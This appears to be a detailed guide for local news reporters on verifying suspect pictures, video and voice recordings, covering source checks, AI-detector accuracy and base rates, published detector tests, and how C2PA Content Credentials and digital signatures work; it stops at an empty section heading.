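The newspaper has not said how many hours this work took. At least three visual journalists worked on the videos, and the editor estimated that about 50 of the newspaper's 200 journalists were covering the immigration story every day, according to Semafor's *The power of video is real but limited*. Bauder's *In Minneapolis, all-encompassing immigration story tests a newsroom* says few local newsrooms are equipped for such forensic work. But Poynter says nobody needs a six-figure budget or a team of 20 to start.

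Both are probably right. One reporter can slow down three videos in a cheap editing program such as CapCut and carefully describe what they show. But a job that takes four people up to three days needs more staff than many weeklies have. Repeatedly watching someone die is also hard on people. The Wall Street Journal gave its team time off after the Pretti story, but a two-person newsroom would struggle to do the same.

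More footage doesn't always bring agreement. Local experts who reviewed the Good videos for Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, disagreed about how conclusive the videos were. For the first couple of hours after Pretti's death, the footage available to the Wall Street Journal showed mainly officers' backs, until a woman in a pink coat released video from the other side. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* describes how specialist teams published contradictory findings after the 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, and several outlets had to amend their work.

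A newsroom with only one angle can publish what it knows and ask readers for more. Malachy Browne of the New York Times told the Reuters Institute that showing his team's methods attracts people who have more information.

### Checking a voice

A reporter who doubts a recording should call the person whose voice appears to be on it, using a number from the newsroom's own contacts or an official directory, never one that came with the recording. A voice can be faked as easily on a call as in a recording. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from what sounded like his boss, asking for a large transfer of money. The fraud came to light only after a second call, which came from an Austrian number.

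A bare "Did you say this?" gets a bare denial, which a guilty person would also give. More useful questions produce something to check:

- Are any of these words yours, and if so, when and where did you say them?
- Who else was there, and did anyone else record it?
- What came just before and after this passage?
- Where were you at the time the recording was supposedly made?

If the person says the clip comes from Tuesday's budget meeting and the clerk taped it, the reporter can get the tape. Councils, courts and broadcasters often keep full recordings, and comparing one with the clip can reveal cuts, added words or a change of speed. In 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to 75% of its normal speed and altered the pitch so that she seemed drunk. At that speed, a 60-second passage lasts 80 seconds, so a reporter with the original could detect the change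 by timing the same passage in both versions.

There may be no fuller recording of a private conversation, such as the one the Pikesville principal supposedly had. In that case, the reporter can only question people who might have been in the room and look into anyone with a reason to fake the recording. Listening for a robotic rhythm is unreliable, because software can now clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and many real people sound flat on voicemail.

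### A free plug-in for the routine work

The Verification Plugin, a browser extension also known as InVID-WeVerify, combines many of these checks. It can pull still frames from a video for a reverse image search, magnify a picture, read its metadata and any text in it, and help work out where it was taken. It also looks for signed provenance records and runs automated detectors.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part called the Verification Assistant. The user pastes in a web address or uploads a file. The Assistant extracts the text, pictures, videos and links, searches a database for claims and images that fact-checkers have debunked, and warns of websites that appear on lists of unreliable sources. It then recommends tools for each picture or video. The search for earlier debunks may be the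 most useful function for a small newsroom, because someone else may already have checked the same item.

The developers, from the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP, report more than 140,000 users for the whole plug-in. The Assistant received 18,106 requests in 2025, or about 50 a day worldwide. Almost 31% of requests produced errors when the Assistant tried to collect a page's contents, because the address was wrong or the site was inaccessible. Uploading a saved copy avoids that problem.

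The developers surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who rated their overall satisfaction with the Assistant at 3.56 out of 5. Most respondents worked for organisations such as AFP, Al Jazeera and Deutsche Welle, and about 61% used the tool often or very often, so the survey doesn't show how well it would suit a reporter at a weekly paper. The developers also held sessions in which journalists and fact-checkers tried the tool on real material, but they don't report how often it helped participants reach the right answer.

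Such gaps are common. Princeton published a guide to tools for newsrooms in August 2026, and Chen says in introducing it that the university has not independently tested every tool it lists.

### Do local reporters have an advantage?

Several cases suggest that local newsrooms have an advantage. Josie Albertson-Grove of the Star Tribune lives about a block from where Pretti died and was among the first journalists there. Bauder reports that her knowledge of the area and its people helped reconstruct the shooting. Two small outlets, the Minnesota Reformer and Alpha News, were the first to publish videos that millions of people later watched, according to a commentary in NewsBlues' *One Week in Minneapolis* (2026).

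But being local doesn't help with everything. Lead Stories debunked the Chillicothe stabbing from a distance. The Star Tribune's editor told Semafor that her reporters were at first slower than national outlets to get answers from the federal government, because those outlets had better connections. Going to the scene can also be dangerous. Nieman Reports' *Navigating Hostile Terrain at Home* describes how a photographer named Neri reached the site of Pretti's death as the agents were preparing to leave, and worked through tear gas in cold that froze her gas mask.

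Nobody seems to have compared local and outside reporters on the same set of files, so the size of local reporters' advantage is unknown. It is probably largest for a picture of a nearby place, which they can visit, and smallest for a recording of a private conversation, which they can't check that way.

### Do visible flaws still give AI images away?

Reporters can sometimes spot a fake by looking for visible flaws, but the absence of flaws is no longer even weak evidence that a picture is real. Extra fingers and garbled writing on protest signs used to be common signs of a fake, but the leading image generators had largely fixed both by 2025. Van Ess watched an experienced fact-checker declare an AI-generated image authentic because a hand in it had five fingers. To demonstrate how easily fakes can be made, Van Ess created a fake political scandal, with newsreaders and protest footage,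 in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

He suggests looking at geometry instead. In a real photograph, the parallel edges of a building should converge on a single point when extended, and shadows from one sun should be consistent. The optics are sound, but his example of AI getting shadows wrong comes from DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, and he offers no test of how often current models make such mistakes. His advice also isn't entirely consistent, since the questions he gave Poynter in February 2026 still include fingers, teeth and text.

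Van Ess also warns against pictures that look too polished for the situation, such as a disaster victim with perfect hair. This check may catch a careless fake, but it won't catch one that imitates footage from a bad camera. The Poynter guide describes making a realistic doorbell video of a masked attacker in a few minutes.

Looking for flaws helps even less when AI has changed only one detail of a real photograph, such as a badge on a uniform, because nearly everything in it will look right. Real pictures can also look odd, since phones smooth skin and compression smears fine detail. Reporters have good reason not to proceed with a picture that shows an impossible staircase, but waxy skin only warrants a call to the photographer.

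### When the things to check against are fake too

All these checks compare a file with something else, such as a map, a website or a person, and forgers can fake many of those too. Schellmann and colleagues describe fake organisations that have working websites, web addresses with plausible histories, and invented records. They also found that journalists often have no reliable way to tell whether they are talking to a human on a phone or Zoom call. Some technical tests exist, but a reporter can't always ask a nervous source to take one.

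The damage is greatest when several apparent confirmations come from the same forger. Suppose, to use invented odds, that each of three checks would pass a fake one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all three will pass the same fake one time in a thousand. But if one person built the charity's website, wrote its press release and answers its phone, a reporter who believes the website will probably believe the rest. The chance of being fooled then rises back towards one in ten, so three sources can be worth little more than one.

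A reporter needs at least one check that the sender didn't supply and couldn't easily have prepared, such as a phone number from before the story broke, a paper record at the county office, or a neighbour the reporter picks by knocking on a door. On a video call with an unknown source, asking about the town is a better test than asking them to wave at the camera, though a well-prepared impostor could look up the answer. Meeting in person is much safer. If that isn't possible, someone the newsroom already trusts may be able to confirm that the source exists and that the phone number belongs to them.

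## How reliable are AI detectors for news work?

In tests published in 2026, the accuracy of AI detectors ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending on the tool and on the files the testers chose. Detectors do at least give reporters a way to check a file without relying on its sender. They usually return a result within seconds, and the reporter doesn't need to know anything about the place or the source.

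### How a detector produces a score

Developers start with a large collection of files that they have labelled as real or AI-made. They run the files through a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which gives each file a score s between 0 and 1. Training software then compares the score with the label and calculates a penalty. A common formula is

−log(s) for a fake, and −log(1 − s) for a real file

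so a fake that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while a fake that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The software adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process many times.

The network ends up relying on whatever patterns best separate the two groups, such as faint regularities in the noise of an image. The developers don't choose these patterns, and some may have nothing to do with AI. If most of the real pictures in the collection are sharp, for example, blur may push a score towards "fake". (A watermark checker works differently, by looking for a signal that the maker of an AI tool put there on purpose.)

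A score of 0.7, which most tools display as 70%, is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that AI made 70% of the picture. At best, it means that 70% of the files with that score were fakes when the developers tested the detector. Even that holds only where fakes are equally common. Suppose half of the developers' files were fakes, but only 4% of the pictures a newsroom receives are. The reporter can correct for this by multiplying the odds that the score implies by the newsroom's own odds of a fake:

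(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 0.097

Odds of 0.097 to 1 are a probability of about 9%, so in this newsroom, a picture that the tool rates "70% likely AI" is probably real.

The vendor picks a cut-off to turn a detector's score into a yes or no. NPR (2024) submitted 84 audio clips to a tool called AI Voice Detector, whose chief executive said that a score of 60% or more meant AI. By that rule, the tool was wrong about 20 of the clips. After the interview, the company left most of the scores unchanged but added an explanation that described clips scoring 80% or more as "highly likely" to be AI. A higher cut-off flags fewer real clips as AI but misses more fakes, so a vendor can change its error rates without improving the detector.

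Schellmann and colleagues report that journalists at the Princeton workshop complained that a 70% rating doesn't help them. They would rather have a plain yes or no, and they can't explain the number to readers because the tools rarely show how they arrived at it. The second complaint is stronger, because a yes or no would be just as uncertain but would hide the uncertainty behind a cut-off that somebody else chose. The Columbia Journalism Review's guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) points out that a result such as "70 percent human" doesn't show which part of a picture AI changed or whether the change affects its meaning, and an editor needs to know both.

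### Why everyday files cause errors

Many of the patterns that detectors rely on are in an image's fine detail. JPEG compression and messaging apps discard this detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Compression or resizing can erase the traces of AI from a fake, or leave marks on a real picture that resemble those traces.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, arranges expert analysis of suspected fakes for journalists and fact-checkers. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on WITNESS's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with the people involved. It concludes that detectors work best on near-original files, which reporters rarely have. The tools did not work on a video that seemed to show the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine, because its picture quality was too poor. In another case, journalists in Mexico ran an original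 photograph and a fake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one tool labelled the original as manipulated.

Small changes to a file can reverse a detector's result. In February 2024, testers lowered the resolution of a famous deepfake of Barack Obama and trimmed the end, and a detection tool then classed it as "not a deepfake", according to the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. That tool is now old, but a clip that has passed through several phones has usually lost quality in much the same way.

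Audio can also be hard for detectors to assess. Loud music obscured the evidence in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices did the same in a supposed phone call from India. Detectors could not determine whether a walkie-talkie recording from the Sudanese civil war was AI-generated, because radio speech covers different frequencies from the speech in their training data. A local reporter checking a clip of police radio could have the same problem.

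Detectors also miss fakes from generators that were not in their training data. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told CJR (*Do AI Detection Tools Work?*, 2025) that detectors go out of date unless developers keep adding new kinds of fakes to the training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) found that leading detectors did far worse on fakes that had circulated in 2024 than on older academic collections. Open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on such fakes, which supports Lyu's explanation.

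*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) used more than 500,000 images to test detectors, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture, so guessing would result in an AUC of 50%.

A skilled forger can also study how detectors work and adjust a fake to get past them. A low score is therefore weakest as evidence that a file is authentic when the likely sender has money and a motive, such as a foreign influence operation in the week before an election.

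The evidence on faces and languages is less consistent. Experts who work with WITNESS found that popular detectors were trained largely on white faces and were more likely to label content showing other people as fake. Dark skin and heavy compression together hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. For audio, *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports severe biases by language, speaker's gender and sound quality, even in detectors that score well overall. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) also found that a detector got worse on unfamiliar languages and flagged recordings as fake after harmless clean-up.

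By contrast, *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) found that large speech models performed well across languages even when fine-tuned only on English. It concluded that the realism of the fake matters more than the language. Language may be a smaller problem for the best models, but a station with Somali-speaking listeners still can't assume that a vendor's accuracy figure for English applies to Somali audio.

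### Three tests on pictures

In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard tested five image detectors on photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 real images from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth and used AI tools to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship. They used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted any score of 50% or more as "AI".

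| Detector | Real pictures called AI | Lightly edited pictures called AI | Heavily edited pictures called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Together, the tools wrongly labelled real pictures as AI-made 10 times out of 75 (13.3%). The two tools that never made this mistake also missed more heavy edits than the others, because a higher cut-off for flagging a picture reduces false alarms but lets more edits through.

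NewsGuard reports that Hive caught nine of the 15 heavy edits, or 73.33%, but nine of 15 is 60%, and 73.33% would be 11. If Hive caught nine, the combined rate for all five tools is 73.33% (55 of 75), so someone may have copied the wrong percentage. NewsGuard doesn't appear to have published a correction. Hive ranks fourth of the five tools either way.

At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, partly because the tools define AI images differently. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said his tool counts a real photograph with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder said its basic model only looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. A newsroom that wants to know whether a picture is misleading may not find either definition very useful, since a photograph with brighter lighting can still be accurate.

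Fifteen pictures is also a very small sample. A tool that wrongly flagged 18% of real photographs would get through 15 without an error about one time in 20, so the perfect results of Hive and Sightengine don't prove that they are safe to rely on. War pictures may be unusually hard for detectors, too. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, blamed false positives on compression, odd lighting, high contrast and blur, and said conflict photographs often have several of these. Phone pictures of a house fire at night often have several of them too.

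The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* covered more kinds of media in early 2026. Its reporters ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools recognised a simple AI portrait of two people laughing. They had more trouble with an AI image of an invented seaside port, possibly because some detectors are trained mainly on faces for fraud prevention. The few tools that could analyse video did well on real recordings but had mixed results on fakes.

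Overall, the Times found that the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. This may not conflict with NewsGuard's warning about false positives, because the two tests used different real pictures and NewsGuard's false positives came from only three tools, with ScamAI responsible for six of the ten. An average false positive rate for AI detectors therefore isn't much help to an editor choosing one.

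The Times also tested the detectors on the White House's altered photograph of the woman arrested in Minneapolis, which added tears and darkened her skin. Most of the detectors classed it as real. They also missed most of the alterations in the newspaper's own test pictures. This is a serious weakness for local news, because someone who wants to smear a mayor can simply alter part of a real photograph. A detector that gives one score to the whole image can easily miss the altered part when nearly everything else came from a camera.

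The third test, reported in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), compared three free AI classifiers, which are detectors that return a verdict and a score, with an investigator who had law enforcement experience. The investigator first judged 150 images, 90 of them fake, without knowing the answers and using only the zoom. The researchers then ran the same images through the classifiers.

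The investigator was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for FaceOnLive, the best classifier, 68% for Bitmind and 66% for DecopyAI. All three classifiers correctly identified more than 90% of the real pictures, but they detected only 70%, 52% and 48% of the fakes, respectively. They all missed the ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

The study also tested three forensic tools on a separate set of 100 images. These tools don't give a verdict, so a person has to interpret their output. One common method, error level analysis, resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes, since a pasted object may have a different compression history from its surroundings. With the InVID-WeVerify plug-in's forensic filters, the investigators caught 87% of the fakes but correctly cleared only 14 of the 37 real images. (The paper's text gives 83% for fakes, but only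 87% fits its accuracy figure.) Some of the real images had ordinary edits, which can leave the same marks as a forgery. Forensically did best on real images, correctly clearing 70% of them.

These were trained investigators, and a reporter who uses the filters twice a year is unlikely to do better. The human score of 94% is also only partly encouraging, because it comes from one person, most of the images were faces, and many came from older generators. The investigator relied on mismatched eyes, odd teeth and implausible skin, which newer generators are less likely to produce. The abstract of the conference version is more cautious. In it, Rettinger and colleagues recommend that investigators use the tools for early sorting and never as evidence on their own.

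*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) supports that caution. It tested detectors on a database of political deepfakes that had appeared on social media since 2018. Detectors from universities and governments did relatively badly. Commercial tools did better but still often classified fakes as real. Video was harder to classify than still images.

Editors could have better evidence if vendors used a common test. *MNW benchmark* (Alimardani, Anlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 50,000 generated files, plus real cases that journalists and human rights workers had come across. Microsoft, one of the partners behind it, lists the collection's latest update as spring 2026. A vendor's score on such a collection would be more informative than the accuracy figure on its home page, which usually comes from a test the vendor chose.

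### Cloned voices

The best audio detectors look much more accurate than the image detectors. Podonos, which evaluates voice software, runs a leaderboard that tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them real, and keeps the correct answers secret. In the release of 29 October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems were right at least 95% of the time. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that two models from their own company, Neural Defend, made three errors each.

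Other well-known detectors did much worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips. Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real speech as fake and rejected about a sixth of the files, including every clip shorter than a second and a half. Nine of the 11 models that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, which is close to guessing. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* advises buyers to consider which type of error would do the most harm. If an editor receives a leaked recording of a school principal, missing a fake could ruin an innocent person, but the editor could also drop a true story because a detector wrongly flagged the recording.

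The clips are unlike most recordings that reach a newsroom. They last less than five seconds on average, and the real ones come from public collections of clear speech, which some detectors may have been trained on. Most vendors ran their own software and sent in the answers, and under rules introduced in October they see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos has also released versions of the clips that sound like phone calls. These would be a better test of how detectors handle a suspicious voicemail, but Podonos had published no results for them by the end of October.

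*Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), used messier material. In August 2025, two DW staff members assembled ten samples in several languages, including clips from social media and recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech. Hiya's detector, which is built into the InVID-WeVerify plug-in, got four right and three wrong, and gave no clear result for the other three. On the Podonos leaderboard 14 months later, Hiya scored 99.1% on the files it accepted. The detector may have improved in between, and the versions may differ, but the leaderboard's easier clips probably explain part of the gap.

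Deepfake Total, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, got seven of DW's ten samples right and one wrong. DeepFake-O-Meter, a research platform at the University at Buffalo, offers six audio models, whose scores for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%, and a reporter would have no basis for choosing among them. Ten samples are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and DW discloses working relationships involving both Hiya and Fraunhofer, but its test used the kind of files that reporters deal with.

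The Times got better results with audio. Seven of the tools it tested could check sound, and Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, recognising synthetic voices even after heavy alteration.

Detectors also judge speech more accurately than unaided listeners. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, and its own detector was right 94.5% of the time. The listeners correctly identified 71% of fakes, about the same as in a smaller 2021 study, but only 64% of real clips, down from 73%, so people seem to have become more suspicious of everything they hear.

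### Why most flags can be wrong

When real files greatly outnumber fakes, a detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the files it flags.

As an illustration, suppose readers send a newsroom 1,000 pictures, 40 of them fake, and a detector flags 75% of the fakes and 13.3% of the real pictures. The 13.3% is NewsGuard's combined figure, and the 75% is close to the tools' combined result on heavy edits. The number of fakes is invented.

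The detector flags 30 of the 40 fakes. It also flags 128 of the 960 real pictures. That makes 158 flags, of which 30 are right, or 19%. In general, if p is the share of fakes, d the share of fakes that the tool flags, and f its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If half of the pictures were fake, the same tool would flag 375 fakes and about 67 real pictures. A flag would then be right about 85% of the time, only because the mix of pictures had changed.

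Catching more fakes would hardly help the first newsroom. Even if the tool caught all 40, only 24% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise this to about 75%. An editor comparing tools for routine screening should therefore ask about false positives first, though vendors more often advertise overall accuracy.

Of the 842 pictures the tool did not flag, ten are fakes it missed, so about 98.8% are real. Since 96% of all the pictures were real to begin with, a picture without a flag is only slightly more likely to be real than an unchecked one.

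Editors can get more reliable results by using a detector only on files they already have reason to doubt. If the sender won't answer questions and the shadows don't fit the stated time, the chance of a fake is well above 4%, so a flag is more likely to be correct. This fits the Times' conclusion that detectors can help confirm a suspicion but can't settle whether a file is fake.

Running a second detector may help less than expected, because both tools can make the same mistakes. If two tools with these rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 22 of the 40 fakes and 17 of the 960 real pictures, so a double flag would be right 57% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, that figure would stay at 19%. Real tools are somewhere in between. NewsGuard's results show that they often disagree, but detectors trained on similar data can be misled by the same blur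 or miss the same generator, as all three classifiers did with HeyGen. Several of the InVID-WeVerify filters flagged the same part of a genuine photograph, apparently because it contained a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background.

Agreement between a tool and a person may be more reliable, because they use different evidence. In the Dublin study, when the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. But the person has to reach a judgement before seeing the tool's result. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi, which the CJR guide describes, journalists sometimes relied too heavily on a detector when it matched their first instinct or when their other checks were inconclusive. When it contradicted their other checks, it often left them more uncertain.

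### A real video that scored 96.9%

In March 2026, during the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. People pointed to a blurry frame from a press conference in which he seemed to have six fingers. On 15 March he posted a video of himself ordering coffee at a café near Jerusalem and holding up both hands. Hive, an AI detector, rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and users on X shared the result as proof that he had been killed.

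The video was genuine, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, compared the video with footage of the café's interior from September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three expert teams. According to Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, the teams used tools that analyze lip movements, face swaps and motion, and found no significant evidence of AI. The detection company GetReal also found none, though researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

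The high score may have come from the soft background. NewsGuard thinks somebody applied a filter or a light edit, while the experts BOOM consulted thought the phone was probably in portrait mode, which blurs the background automatically. Hive didn't respond to NewsGuard's questions, so the cause is unconfirmed. A few weeks later, Hive flagged none of NewsGuard's 15 real photographs as AI-generated, so a good record on one set of files doesn't guarantee accuracy on another.

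The people who shared the score also treated it as proof of far more than it could show. Even a correct finding that software had blurred the background would not have shown that the scene was invented, let alone that Netanyahu was dead. The café's pictures and the beams in its ceiling were much better evidence, and a local reporter could collect the same kind of evidence for a video filmed at a diner in town.

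Developers generally agree that a score is only one input. Baroud told NewsGuard that journalists should combine it with source checks, reverse image searches and metadata. Emmanuelle Saliba, a former television journalist who joined GetReal, told CJR that the company's tool is one "layer of confirmation". This advice is sensible, but the industry's marketing makes stronger claims. In 2025 Hive claimed on its website to have "solved" the problem, and AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy based on its own evaluation of an academic dataset.

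### Asking a chatbot

Chatbots are the easiest detectors to reach, since many reporters already have one open. The Times asked ChatGPT to make a picture of two people laughing and then to check it. ChatGPT failed to recognise the image it had created moments earlier. (The Times is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.)

Grok, the chatbot built into X, made the Netanyahu rumour worse. It cited the six fingers as a sign of AI after fact-checkers had explained them as an optical illusion. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that when users asked about the café video, Grok replied that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. Much of its stated reasoning was that no such event existed or had appeared in the news, which is a poor test for a video posted the same day and is not based on the image itself.

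A chatbot's percentage may just be part of the text it generates, with no tested error rate behind it. Still, *Fit for Purpose?* found that paid models that handle both images and text did relatively well among the systems it tested, although they often accepted fakes as real. Current chatbots are also more capable than the versions in these tests. A reporter can reasonably ask one which details of a picture deserve a closer look, as the BBC journalist did with the Carlisle bridge, and then check those details by other means.

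### Price, privacy and closures

Several detectors are free but usually have limits. When DW tested them, DeepFake-O-Meter required a login and gave new users 30 credits. Hiya's version in the plug-in also required a login and failed on files longer than five minutes. Deepfake Total needed no login but analysed at most 120 seconds at a time, so a reporter with a recording of a council meeting would have to choose which two minutes to check.

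Paid tools and training both cost more per file for a newsroom that checks few files. Paying doesn't guarantee better results, according to anlen and Wojciak, and some services raise their prices once they have enough users.

An upload can also expose a source. Deepfake Total described its service as automatically sharing suspicious files with "the security community", and DW found no clear account of what happened to users' data. A reporter with a confidential recording should find out where the file will go before uploading it.

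Free detectors can disappear. TrueMedia, a non-profit that offered journalists a free detector during the 2024 American election campaign, closed it in January 2025 and released its code, which is little help to a newsroom with nobody to run it. A detector that stays online without updates may be worse than one that closes, because it keeps producing results after its training data has gone out of date.

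TRIED, the WITNESS framework, sets out six criteria for a useful detector, most of which an editor can turn into questions for a vendor:

- **Real conditions:** Has anyone tested it on compressed, noisy files like ours?
- **Explanation:** Does it show which part of a file caused the result, and say what it can't analyse?
- **Access:** Can a reporter without technical training use it, at a price we can afford?
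- **Fairness:** Does it work on the languages, accents and faces in our area?
- **Durability:** When did the developers last update it, and will they withdraw it if they stop?
- **Fit with other checks:** Does the result give us something we can follow up ourselves?

Few vendors publish enough to answer all of these questions. Some detectors also need verified samples of a person to compare with a suspicious recording, and may be unusable when there aren't enough samples. This happened in a WITNESS case involving a local journalist in Venezuela.

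## How do Content Credentials and watermarks work?

Unlike detectors, Content Credentials and watermarks work only if a camera, an editing program or an AI tool has already marked the file. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains in an FAQ for publishers that software for reading Content Credentials reads what an earlier tool or publisher put in the file and tests whether anyone has changed the file since, but does not check for AI.

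### From the camera to the newsroom

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a burst water main with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera records statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. Examples in Nikon's camera manual page *New Setup Menu Item* include the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.

The camera then computes a hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula produces from all the data in the picture. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, a 78-digit number, so two different pictures will practically never share one by accident.

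Next, the camera combines the assertions and the hash into a block of data called the claim, and signs it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is usually stored in the picture file.

A digital signature requires two matching numbers, called keys. The private key stays in the camera, and anyone can have the public key. Tiny numbers can show how RSA, one common signature method, works. Suppose the camera reduces the claim to the number 4, its private key is 7, its public key is 3, and all results are remainders after division by 33. To sign, the camera computes

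4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

so the signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The 4 matches the claim, so whoever signed it had the private key. A reader could guess a private key of 7, but real keys are hundreds of digits long. No publicly known method can compute the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time.

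The photographer emails the original file to a newspaper, where a reporter loads it into a validator, a program that checks manifests. IPTC runs one called Origin Verify. According to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the validator looks for a signed manifest, then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list. It also recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

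If someone makes one pixel slightly brighter before the reporter gets the file, nobody will see the difference, but the two hashes will no longer match and the check will fail. A forger could replace the stored hash with the new one, but this would change the claim. If the altered claim reduces to 5, the old signature still gives 4, and the forger can't make a new signature without the private key. It is much easier to delete the manifest and pass the picture on without it.

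Harmless changes also break the match. Saving the picture at a slightly lower quality changes most of its data, and the hash can't show whether someone compressed the picture or removed a person from it.

### Whose signature counts?

Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a validator also needs to know whose keys they are. A certificate is an electronic document in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches that a public key belongs to a particular product or organisation. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which also depends on a certificate. C2PA uses the same kind of certificate as secure websites (C2PA, 2025). The validator follows a chain from the camera's certificate to the authority that issued it, and accepts the signature if the chain leads to an authority on the trust list.

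In 2025, C2PA launched a conformance programme to decide which products can get such certificates. A manufacturer submits its camera or software to be evaluated on whether it follows the standard and how well it protects its keys. If the product passes, C2PA adds it to a public list, and an authority on the trust list can issue certificates for it.

Each certificate includes an assurance level, which reflects how secure the product is. There were two levels at launch, according to *Raising the bar for trust* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe founded to promote the technology. The programme covers tools, so a camera being on the list doesn't show that its owner writes honest captions.

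Two validators could give different results for the same genuine photograph from 2024 if only one of them uses the interim trust list. Validators used to rely on this list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. A picture signed while its certificate was valid still counts under the old rules, and the Content Authenticity Initiative notes that validators may still use the old list.

### Edits and publishers' names

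The photographer who took the water main picture might crop it in Photoshop before sending it. If she has turned on Content Credentials, Photoshop creates a new manifest that lists the crop, contains a hash of the new version and has its own signature. It also keeps the camera's manifest as what C2PA calls an "ingredient". If she then uses AI to fill in a corner of the sky, Photoshop can record that too.

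An editor can learn more from such a history than from a detector's score, because the history may show where the file was edited and include a thumbnail of the earlier version. But it can be incomplete, because software that doesn't support the standard may break or drop it, and a program may not recognise AI-made material pasted in from elsewhere.

A publisher adds its name separately, using an identity assertion designed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which writes additions to the C2PA standard. The person or organisation named signs this assertion with a different certificate from the one used by the software that produced the file. A newspaper's picture can therefore contain both the software's signature and the newspaper's, which CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes as an independent trust signal. Without the newspaper's signature, a valid record may show which program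 exported the picture but not which newspaper published it.

Validators need a separate trust list for publishers' certificates, and IPTC maintains one called the Verified News Publishers List. To join, an organisation has to show that it publishes news, but IPTC does not judge the quality or truth of what the organisation publishes.

A news picture may have a valid record that contains nothing about the camera. IPTC currently advises publishers to remove all earlier records before publication and add a new one with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This is meant to protect sources, since a camera's record can reveal where and exactly when someone was filming. Publishers are advised to remove the records entirely because few tools can yet remove single entries from a signed history. A reporter who finds no camera information in another outlet's picture can ask that outlet's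 photo desk for the original.

### When a Nikon camera signed a picture it hadn't taken

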